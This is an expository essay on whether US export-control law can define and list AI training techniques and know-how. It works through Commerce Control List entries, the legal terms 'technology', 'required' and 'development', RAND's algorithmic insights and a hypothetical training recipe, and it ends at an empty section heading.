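# Writing export-control definitions for AI techniques and training know-how

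## How a control list works and what AI know-how consists of

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rivals and embargoed states. The main instrument is the control list, which sets out in law the goods, software and technology that need a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the Commerce Control List under the Export Administration Regulations.

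Since October 2022, that list has covered the chips developers use to train advanced AI models. Chips are easy to list because they are physical objects that get shipped and their speed can be measured. Training techniques are valuable too, and a competitor who learned them could make do with fewer chips, but they have no part numbers or datasheets. Whether a list can describe them depends on how an entry works and what the know-how consists of.

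### The parts of an entry

Every entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, that briefly describes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts the list into ten categories, from 0 for nuclear materials to 9 for aerospace and propulsion. Each category has the same five groups: A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The first 0 is the code for national security reasons, and the 9 marks a control that the United States imposes without agreement among partner governments. The last digit only distinguishes the entry from its neighbours.

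Four blocks of text follow the number. The first is a heading that describes the item. The second covers licence requirements, giving the reasons for control and referring to a chart of countries. The third lists exceptions that may let an exporter ship without applying for a licence. The substance is in the fourth, the "List of Items Controlled", which contains the technical description, any definitions specific to the entry, and cross-references to other agencies' lists. Words in double quotation marks have fixed meanings, which exporters can look up in the BIS glossary, *Definitions of Terms*.

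What decides whether a given chip falls under 3A090 is a control parameter, meaning a measurable property with a threshold attached. BIS rebuilt the entry in October 2023, in the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced an older paragraph and its four sub-paragraphs with two simpler ones. The main measure is "total processing performance", which a technical note in the entry defines by a formula:

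total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

Paragraph .a covers a chip that scores 4,800 or more, or one that scores 1,600 or more and has a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. This second test stops a maker from avoiding the control by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each score under 4,800. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips, with scores from 1,600 or 2,400 upwards depending on density. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 and falls just inside paragraph .a. Anyone with the datasheet can do this calculation. Entries also contain exclusions. One of the notes to 3A090 excludes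 a chip from paragraph .b if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

Entries for know-how look quite different because they usually rely on a product entry for their precision. In export law, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, including know-how that one person passes to another by teaching or advice. Entry 4E980, for example, covers technology for developing, producing or using whatever falls under 4A980. It gives no technical figures and describes no technique, because all the technical detail is in the equipment entry, 4A980.

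### Lists, end uses and end users

Whether a list-based control applies depends on what the item is. An A100 falls under 3A090 whether the buyer runs a hospital or a missile programme, although whether BIS grants a licence may then depend on the destination and the buyer.

Governments also control unlisted items based on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with them. Kolja Brockmann explains in a backgrounder for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that these "catch-all" controls may require a licence for unlisted software or technology bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. End-user controls apply to named parties. For example, BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to it in October 2023.

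To comply with a control list, an exporter has to know the product, which it often made, while an end-use control requires it to know the customer and sometimes the customer's customers. For example, a BIS rule of November 2026 applies where an exporter has "knowledge" that chips will go to a data centre serving companies from certain countries.

Two more rules apply to know-how. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats the explanation as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export". The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* generally excludes published information and information that arises from fundamental research from the rules.

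### How developers make a model

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Developers begin by choosing an architecture, which is the plan for how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. They also collect data, which for a language model is mostly text and computer code, then filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind to use.

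Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of fragments. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which reaches figures such as 10^26 for the largest models.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using answers that people have ranked or problems whose solutions a computer can check. They then run the finished model for users, which is called inference, and look for ways to make each answer cheaper or better.

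At every stage, developers have to make decisions that no textbook settles, such as what mixture of data to use, how fast the weights should change, or what to do when a run costing millions of dollars becomes unstable. Laboratories learn the answers by experiment and keep many of them secret.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, calls this know-how "algorithmic insights". It defines them as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some comparable quality. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, and the paper sorts insights into three categories.

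Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. One example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in which each fragment of a text can draw information directly from the other fragments available to the model. Post-training insights make an existing model more capable, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. The remaining category, inference and deployment optimisation, includes quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so the model needs less memory and often runs faster.

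The categories overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, under inference and deployment because developers use it to make models cheaper to run, but it is also a training method. Mixture-of-experts routing, in which only part of a model works on each fragment of input, saves computation at inference, but developers have to build it into the architecture beforehand. A security team can tolerate this overlap, but a regulator who wrote a separate entry for each category could not, because an exporter would have to know which entry applied.

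RAND's definition is clearer about what it excludes. It leaves out model weights, raw datasets, computing power and machine-learning knowledge that is already public, such as the general idea of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. A proprietary implementation of a public idea can still count. A method for cleaning data is an insight, but the cleaned data is not. These distinctions matter because each asset gives a recipient something different. A chip provides computing capacity, while a file of weights gives an adversary a single finished model that can run immediately. A training method gives nothing until someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model they build afterwards. The separation is imperfect, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out part of how the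 developer made them.

Suppose a US laboratory has an unpublished training method, the "sample recipe", that reaches a fixed capability with one third of the usual training compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a threefold saving equals roughly thirteen months of progress by the whole field. A rival who obtained the sample recipe would gain those months, or could train the same model on a third of the chips.

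RAND wrote its definition for companies deciding what to protect, and it would be unusable as law. It sets no numerical threshold for "materially improve", and it is deliberately broad, leaving each organisation to choose which insights deserve protection. The definition identifies the kind of thing a control would have to describe but supplies no control parameter.

### What the US list covers in December 2026

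In January 2025, BIS added model weights to the control list through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The entry's number classified the weights as technology in the computers category. After a change of administration, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. It formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), counts 4E091 among the provisions removed.

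The list still covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, along with related software and technology. It has no entry for model weights or for training know-how as such. A technology entry must refer to a listed product, and model weights are no longer listed. Know-how for a model inside another listed product, such as a weapon component, may fall under that product's technology entry. The sample recipe, which improves models in general, would ordinarily be classified as EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most destinations without a licence if no end-use or end-user control applies.

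US rules have also changed their term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use. BIS followed it in the November rule, using "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms. A footnote notes the substitution but defines neither the old term nor the new one. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more able than any human, but an "SI semiconductor" in a BIS rule is what the bureau used to call an AI chip. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended nine days after the BIS rule took effect. The new name doesn't change what 3A090 controls, because the entry sets its thresholds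 by processing performance.

### Five tests for a definition

A definition of AI know-how is worth putting on a control list only if it meets five tests. It must cover the know-how that matters, exclude the rest, be clear enough for exporters to apply before they export, last for a reasonable time, and not itself reveal the secret know-how. BIS has struggled with most of these tests even for chips, and its experience there is the best available guide to how they work.

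A control list entry can miss items that matter even when those items are chips. BIS had to rewrite 3A090 after a year because chips outside the original entry could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside it, as BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry measured the right sort of thing but set the threshold in the wrong place. For know-how, the equivalent failure would be a definition that doesn't cover the sample recipe.

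It is just as easy to write a definition that is too broad. Brockmann argues in the SIPRI backgrounder that controlling every transfer of widely applicable data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade. He adds that basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would mostly fail the legal test of "required", which limits a technology control to information peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. An entry that copied RAND's wording would lack that limit, so it would cover the unpublished tweak a hospital's software supplier uses to speed up its image classifier, as well as the methods behind the most capable models.

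A definition can also be correct but unusable by the person who must apply it. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, were supposed to check whether a customer's chip met the 3A090 thresholds. The calculation takes a minute with an accurate datasheet, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that foundries often could not do it. Customers could misstate the performance, contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and another company could later combine the chips into a package that exceeded the limit. BIS had offered a rule of thumb that treated designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, but chips with fewer transistors turned out to meet the threshold as well.

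BIS's remedy, introduced in January 2025, was to presume that certain logic chips exported by foundries and packaging firms fall under 3A090.a. The presumption applies to chips made on what the industry calls the 16/14-nanometre node or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. This made the rule easier to apply, because a foundry knows both facts about its own production line. But the broader rule also covered many harmless chips, so BIS had to add three ways of overcoming the presumption, including lists of approved designers and packaging firms. There is less room for such exceptions with know-how, because the export may be one sentence at a whiteboard, and the engineer has to know before speaking whether it is controlled.

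Lasting controls are harder to write for methods than for machines. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will need about an eighth of that in two years, and a threshold fixed at today's figure would miss the later version. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights confer an advantage for only weeks, before a rival finds the same thing or something better replaces them, while others stay valuable for years. A slow rulemaking could finish after the short-lived ones have lost their value.

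The last test is hardly an issue for chips. A score of 4,800 puts a chip in paragraph .a of 3A090 whatever its density, and publishing that number doesn't teach anyone how to build a chip that fast. But some training techniques can be explained in a few sentences of ordinary conversation. Because the Commerce Control List is public, if BIS described the sample recipe closely enough for an engineer to recognise it, a foreign laboratory could read the description and try the method.

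## Why training techniques are hard to describe in a regulation

Suppose the sample recipe used to test a legal definition has two parts. The first is a data-ordering schedule, which sets when each kind of text is used in training. The run starts with mostly ordinary web pages, then uses a rising share of mathematics and computer code, with the most carefully filtered documents in the last tenth. The second part is a group of settings for the optimiser, the algorithm that calculates how far to move each weight after every measurement of error. The main setting is the learning rate, which governs the size of those moves and, in this recipe, drops whenever the data mixture changes. Together, the two parts reduce a pretraining run that would normally take 10^26 operations to about 3.3 × 10^25.

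### One method in four forms

Inside the laboratory, the recipe exists in several forms at once.

| Form | What it contains | What a recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A program of perhaps 2,000 lines that sorts the data into stages and changes the settings during the run | The values that make it work |
| Configuration file | About 40 values, such as the learning rate at each stage | The program that reads them |
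| Internal memo | Two pages on the idea, the test results and why the two parts belong together | A working implementation, which a good team could write |
| What its authors remember | The idea, the failed attempts and the signs that a run is going wrong | Some of the exact values |

A training technique can be recorded in code, a configuration file or a memo, or an engineer can explain it in conversation. A regulation that described only code would miss the memo, and one that described only documents would miss the conversation. Export law partly addresses this because its definition of "technology" includes teaching and advice. Some forty governments coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose definition, as quoted in Brockmann's SIPRI backgrounder, also names plans, formulae and manuals. It can therefore cover both the memo and the conversation. But Brockmann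 notes that AI algorithms may count as either software or technology. The code would probably need a software entry and the memo a technology entry, while lawyers could argue about which category the configuration file belongs in.

Both entries would still have to identify the method, and no single form of the method identifies it reliably. An engineer could rewrite the code in another programming language and shift each of the 40 values by a few per cent without losing much of the saving. A description specific enough to identify the original file would not cover the altered one. To cover both, the drafter has to describe the idea they share.

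### What RAND's six properties do to a definition

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its value to a thief (transferability and shelf life). They wrote the list for security teams, but each property also makes a control harder to draft.

Very short and very long techniques are both hard to define. If a technique fits in two sentences, the drafter can hardly describe it without disclosing it. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, far too much for an entry to disclose, but an exporter might send only a tenth of it, and the drafter would have to specify whether the entry covers that part. Chip companies have already faced this second problem. In September 2024, BIS listed software, under 3D907, that reconstructs a chip's layout from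 microscope images. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US chip industry's trade body, asked in its comments whether the entry also covered software that could recover only part of the layout.

Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Each of them would have to be able to apply the definition, and each explanation to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export. The data team, the engineers who run the computing cluster and whoever watches the run overnight would all need the sample recipe. The medium matters because an entry has to cover every form in which those people hold the recipe, including their memories.

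Observability is the degree to which outsiders can detect an insight from a system's behaviour. RAND's example of an easily noticed insight is the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Other insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no obvious sign. If BIS suspected that a foreign laboratory had obtained the sample recipe, the laboratory's published model would probably not show whether it had. Officials would need evidence of the transfer itself, and Brockmann points out that such transfers are much less visible to them than shipments, so enforcement relies on specialised audits and digital forensics. If an insight is easy to observe, foreign rivals can work it out for themselves while the entry restricts only the exporter.

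Some training methods work across many kinds of model. A control entry that mentioned only language models would miss the same method when a developer applied it to a model of protein structures, while an entry that mentioned no kind of model would cover a great deal of ordinary research. How long a method stays useful determines whether it is still worth controlling by the time the rule takes effect.

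RAND's evidence for all this is mainly expert judgement. Twenty specialists in security engineering and in AI research, safety, hardware and software security contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten asynchronously. Before the workshop, they assessed what different attackers could do and how well five levels of security would stop them. The researchers then coded the discussion notes, interviewed some participants again and compared the results with published cases of theft and espionage. The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use several routes, including leaks through former employees.

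RAND found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and this is the finding that matters most for a control list. Its main example is the transformer's attention mechanism. According to workshop participants, an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND chose not to estimate the value of particular insights, so the finding is not based on a calculation. Even so, the transformer example is enough to rule out listing only large, elaborate training systems on the assumption that small ideas matter less.

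Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also chose not to draw up a table matching security measures to types of insight. A training recipe exists as code, documents and memory, and can be stolen in any of these forms, so they thought such a table would be incomplete and could mislead. They set out security levels for the whole organisation instead. This approach can work for a security team because it protects everything in the building, but a control list has to identify the item that needs a licence.

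### Failed experiments and tacit skill

Much of what a laboratory knows about training is what doesn't work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure left out earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which developers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The difference shows that the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of learning how to do it, though it doesn't measure spending on failed experiments, since hardware serves many projects.

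Suppose the developers of the sample recipe tried 40 data schedules, of which only the last worked, and each trial used 1 per cent of the compute of a full run. The search would have used 40 per cent. An engineer who told a rival only which 39 schedules had failed would save that rival most of the search without disclosing the recipe.

A technology control is unlikely to reach that conversation. A failed schedule isn't responsible for any performance, so it would probably not count as "required". A drafter could expressly add failed experiments to an entry, but the entry would then cover almost any remark about what a laboratory had tried, and engineers would have trouble knowing when they could talk about their work.

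Some knowledge is never written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. In training a large model, tacit knowledge includes judging from a wobble in the error curve whether to stop a run, and sensing which settings will need to change on a larger cluster.

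The best-known evidence that tacit knowledge matters for security comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons development, and that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. They wrote in The Independent that physicists on the Manhattan Project first thought the hard part would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

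The Nth Country Experiment, however, suggests that capable newcomers can recover much of the explicit knowledge by themselves. As Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified material, and they did. This doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because a design on paper is still some way from a working weapon.

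AI training probably depends less on tacit skill than bomb-making does, since a computer will execute a configuration file exactly as written. Skill is still needed when a foreign laboratory has to adapt the recipe to different chips, different data and a larger model. Materials also matter. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, begins his list of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon with enriched uranium or plutonium, which a government can guard even if the design leaks. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, but the sample recipe reduces how many chips a rival needs.

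Tacit knowledge can't appear in a technical description because nobody has written it down. A regulation can only restrict the people who have this knowledge, by requiring them to get a licence before they teach, advise or work alongside someone else. They still need a definition of the subject to know when that requirement applies.

### Civil uses and the risk of disclosure

Controls on civilian technology are easiest to justify when the item shows some sign of a military purpose. In the SIPRI backgrounder, Brockmann suggests looking for such signs at each stage of an AI system's development. A basic learning algorithm shows almost none. Training data can show more because someone has selected and labelled it for a purpose. Many arms producers also assemble or commission their own data sets, which makes classification easier.

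The sample recipe is near the uninformative end of that range. It would cut the cost of training both a model that picks military targets and one that answers customers' questions about their phone bills, and its 40 values don't indicate which model a buyer plans to train. Agreement between governments wouldn't remove the difficulty either. Brockmann reports that states already interpret the existing tests differently, so two allies could adopt the same wording and control different things.

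A narrower definition would restrict less civil work, but it would also reveal more about the technique, even if it didn't describe the full method. For example, an entry for "technology for ordering pretraining data so as to reduce training compute" would contain no schedule or settings, but it would show every foreign laboratory that the US government believes data ordering yields savings large enough to control. A laboratory with 40 research directions and money for five would then know one direction to fund.

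Consultation adds to the risk. BIS often asks industry whether a new definition is clear, but for the sample recipe, only people who already use something like it could answer well. Companies can mark parts of a comment as confidential, but they must also file a public version, and a detailed objection to an entry on data ordering would be informative. A regulator could avoid this by writing a vague definition, but that definition would also cover the phone-bill model.

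### Why BIS chose model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote an entry for model weights, which it has since removed. It said weights were the valuable part of a model because basic architectures and supporting code are often "either publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering", and reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. From this and the industry's growing use of compute, BIS concluded that it could regulate the spread of advanced AI through chips and weights.

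The argument from reverse engineering is sound for architectures, because developers have published many of them and a model's outputs and speed can reveal part of the design. But it doesn't show that secret training methods are unimportant. The sample recipe belongs to the training process and is neither a basic architecture nor code that runs with the finished model. A rival might study the finished model for months without learning the order of its training data.

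Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, because a training method can improve every later model. They give the example of an adversary who obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before they were published.

Whether that argument holds depends on the adversary. If a rival would otherwise spend 10^26 operations on each new model, stealing the weights of a comparable model saves it 10^26 operations once. The sample recipe saves two thirds of that on every model, so by the second model it has saved about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than the weights did. A criminal group with no cluster could use stolen weights the same day, but the recipe would save it nothing, though it might sell the recipe to someone who has a cluster. Weights are therefore the greater worry with groups that can't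 train a large model, and methods are the greater worry with states and companies that can.

BIS was mainly concerned about countries with their own developers, so its stated reason is weaker than it looks. Weights are still clearly easier for a drafter to describe, because they are a file and an exporter knows whether it is sending one. An entry can cover them without explaining how the developer produced them.

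### A case where BIS did list know-how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written an entry, 3E905, for secret manufacturing know-how in another field, gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In this design the gate encircles the channel that carries the current, which gives tighter control and lets chip makers build smaller, more efficient switches. BIS created the entry on 6 September 2024 in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), citing faster AI and military applications among its reasons.

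The entry covers technology for the development or production of integrated circuits or devices that use these structures, including, under a note, "process recipes". A technical note defines a process recipe as "a set of conditions and parameters for a particular process step". In a chip factory, that might mean the gas, pressure and duration for one round of etching. Such a recipe is very similar to the sample recipe's configuration file, so know-how can be put on a control list even when it is secret and finely detailed.

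BIS did this without publishing any recipes, because the entry identifies recipes by what they make. An engineer can cut through a finished chip and check under an electron microscope whether the gate goes all the way around the channel. The entry covers any recipe specific to making that structure, including recipes BIS has never seen and ones nobody has invented yet. Naming the structure also revealed no secrets, since the whole industry knew it was the next step.

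The shape also helped BIS set limits. The entry excludes vertical gate-all-around designs, such as those in 3D NAND, a common type of memory chip. It applies to process technology exclusively for the gate-all-around structures it covers at a "semiconductor wafer production facility". It excludes the files and software that designers use to lay out a circuit, as well as know-how for qualifying or maintaining the factory's tools.

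BIS added rules about employees to cover the knowledge in people's heads. A general licence lets companies keep sharing the technology, including future versions, with employees from China and certain other countries who were already on staff when the rule took effect. If such an employee leaves, the company must tell BIS within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether that person is moving to one of those countries. This lets BIS track the people most likely to carry tacit skill abroad without having to describe the skill.

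The wording caused difficulties even with a visible structure to refer to. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that BIS had not defined "wafer production facility", and suggested defining it by a minimum number of wafers over a set period. It also asked whether existing staff must already have had access to the technology or only have been employed, because the rule's explanation and its legal text differed. Some manufacturing steps also serve more than one design. BIS noted that makers of the previous generation of transistors also use anisotropic etching, which cuts straight down into the silicon. A company therefore has to decide which of its etching recipes are exclusive to the new structure.

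Software that helps engineers design the chips was harder still to describe, because the transistor is visible but the software is one step removed from it. In a rule published two years earlier (Federal Register, 2022), BIS had listed programs "specially designed" for developing gate-all-around circuits under 3D006. It acknowledged that it could be hard to establish whether a particular program met that description, partly because the relevant details might be proprietary. It explained that such programs are distinguished by their capabilities, not by the type of circuit. BIS delayed the entry by 60 days and asked the public which features made a program particularly suited to developing these circuits.

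A training method is even harder to identify from the product. Some AI know-how leaves a visible structure. For example, anyone with a model's code and weights can see whether it uses mixture-of-experts routing. But if a developer trains two models with the same architecture, one with the sample recipe and one with three times the compute, the two files will have the same size and layout but contain different numbers. Neither has a feature equivalent to the encircling gate, so a drafter would have to refer to the training process or to some measurement of its results.

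## The phrase "technology for development" applied to training a model

Entry 3E905 names the transistor and controls "technology" for its "development" or "production", so it covers etching recipes without describing them. An AI entry could use the same phrase without revealing anything about the sample recipe. But the quoted terms have legal definitions that suit factory products better than AI models, and whether the entry would cover the recipe depends on those definitions.

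### The legal definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the US regulations, defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for another activity listed in an entry, such as repair. The information can take any form, including a table of values or something a visitor learns by looking at equipment, so both the memo and the sample recipe's configuration file can count as technology.

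Information can be technology without being on the control list. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised the glossary, four commenters asked it to change "necessary" to "required" in this definition. It declined because "required" describes technology on the list, and the regulations also apply to unlisted technology, which is EAR99. In the same rule, the bureau suggested a rough guide to whether the regulations apply to information at all, based on whether the holder would readily share it with competitors. A laboratory would not share the sample recipe, so the regulations apply to it. Exporting the recipe to most destinations would need a licence only if an entry on the list covered it.

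Whether technology for development is controlled usually depends on the word "required", which refers only to the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The glossary gives the example of a product X that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz. A manufacturer that adds methods D and E can reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

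"Development" relates to every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing, and includes the "process of transforming design data into a product". "Production" covers all production stages, including manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long held that an entry for "use" technology applies only where all six are present, though an entry can name one of them separately.

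The General Technology Note, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, applies the provisions of a listed item's category to technology "required" for the item's development, production or use. That technology "remains controlled even when applicable to a product controlled at a lower level", so an exporter can't avoid the control on method D by showing that it can also make a less sensitive product.

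In practice, an exporter has to answer three questions:

1. Is there a parent item, meaning a product that has its own entry or that the technology entry describes?
2. Is the information for developing or producing that item?
3. Is the information peculiarly responsible for the characteristic that brings the item under control?

The answer to all three questions is yes for an etching recipe that works only for gate-all-around transistors. Entry 3E905 describes the transistor, the recipe helps to produce it, and the gate would not encircle the channel without the recipe. All three are harder to answer for training know-how.

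### The missing parent item

As of December 2026, training know-how has no parent item because no entry names an AI model or its weights. It also had no parent item while 4E091 was on the list, even though that entry named the weights of certain advanced models.

The general technology entry for computers is 4E001. The *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), quotes its first paragraph, 4E001.a, which covers technology for the development, production or use of equipment listed under 4A and software listed under 4D, with a few exclusions. BIS put model weights under 4E, with technology, so know-how for training them was technology for developing other technology, which 4E001.a, on that wording, does not cover. Paragraph 4E001.b concerns computers above a certain speed, a threshold that BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement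 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) raised from 0.60 to 1.0 trillion weighted operations a second. Paragraph 4E001.c concerns a type of hacking software.

The sample recipe stayed EAR99 because the computers category had no provision on technology for developing 4E items. A lawyer could argue that the General Technology Note covers the recipe, since the note refers to "items" on the control list, and the list's introduction, in eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, counts technology as an item alongside goods and software. The weights would then be an item, and the recipe would be information for developing them. But the note applies only "according to the provisions in each Category", so it can't control technology that no entry covers.

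If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed the weights as software, under 4D instead of 4E, then 4E001.a would have covered the know-how for developing, producing or using them unless BIS wrote an exclusion. The glossary defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers on which the instructions operate, which is a reason not to list them as software. Yet in the rule that created 4E091, BIS described AI models as software programs, so a software entry would have been defensible. Leaving out training know-how was consistent with BIS's intention to regulate AI through chips and weights, whether or not BIS chose 4E for that reason.

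### Is a training run development or production?

A car maker designs a car once and then builds thousands of them, so it is fairly clear where development ends. An AI laboratory trains one set of weights, in a run that may last for months, and then copies the file. If copying is the only serial production, the whole training run comes before it and counts as development.

One could also argue that the training run is production. BIS describes designing a model's architecture and training the model as separate steps. The design exists before the run begins, so the run resembles manufacture. The comparison is weaker when engineers change the data or settings mid-run in response to interim results, since they are then still designing.

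Many technology entries cover both "development" and "production", so an exporter need not decide which one applies. The distinction matters when an entry names only one, as 4E001.c does with "development". If an AI entry used the same wording, a laboratory could argue that its notes on supervising a run belong to production. The sample recipe would also be hard to classify, because its data schedule is fixed before the run but its learning rate changes during the run. A drafter can avoid the argument by naming both activities.

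Under the glossary, anyone who modifies the design of an item creates a new item, and post-training may count as such a modification. BIS gave the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later adapts it for military aircraft. Know-how common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional know-how falls under the stricter military entry. By analogy, if a laboratory trains an unlisted general model further until it becomes a listed one, only the know-how for the further training would need a licence. The pretraining method would not, even though it produces most of the model's ability. The analogy holds only if further training modifies the model's "design". Further training changes the weights but usually not the architecture, and the glossary does not specify which of the two is the design.

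Methods for running a finished model more efficiently fit poorly under "use". Quantisation helps with operation, but nobody overhauls or refurbishes model weights, so an AI technique could hardly involve all six activities that "use" requires. An entry meant to cover inference methods would have to name "operation" separately. Even then, the General Technology Note allows a company licensed to export a product to send the minimum information a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair it. The allowance excludes development and production technology, so a laboratory could send operating instructions with a licensed model but not the sample recipe.

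### A parent item defined by training compute

Suppose BIS supplied a parent item by listing "a model trained with over 10^26 operations", a threshold on training operations like the one in 4E091. The controlled characteristic would then be the number of operations, and know-how would be "required" only if it was peculiarly responsible for taking a training run past 10^26 operations.

Backpropagation is not controlled, because the general method is public and therefore outside the regulations. Even if it were secret, it would still not be controlled, because developers use it to train models of every size, so it corresponds to method A in the 400 MHz example.

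Cluster engineering has a better claim to be "technology for development". If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is about eight years on 1,000 chips or 97 days on 30,000. In practice, to pass the threshold, a laboratory has to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, move data between them quickly and recover when some fail. Few organisations know how to do this, and small runs don't need it.

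This know-how differs somewhat from method D, however. A laboratory whose cluster performs 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days can pass 10^26 by running it for eleven more days, without learning anything new. Methods A, B and C could never make product X run at 400 MHz, however long the factory stayed open, whereas training compute accumulates with time. On a strict reading of the test, nothing is peculiarly responsible for crossing the threshold, because a laboratory that can almost reach it can also cross it.

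The sample recipe fits the definition worst of all. It cuts a run of 10^26 operations to a third without making the model less capable, so the model no longer falls under the entry and the recipe is know-how for developing an unlisted model. If the laboratory instead keeps its compute just above 10^26 and uses the recipe to build a better model, the recipe does help to develop a listed model. But the run would have used as many operations without the recipe, so the recipe is still not responsible for passing the threshold.

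The result is perverse, because the more compute a method saves, the weaker its connection to the controlled characteristic. On a literal reading, a wasteful method that tripled the compute would be more likely to count as "required" than the recipe. Part of this problem exists for ordinary products too. A process that halved the cost of making product X might escape control because it would not be responsible for the product's speed, but the cheaper product would still run at 400 MHz and need a licence. When the threshold measures training compute, however, a saving takes both the method and the model outside the entry.

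### The narrow reading and the wide one

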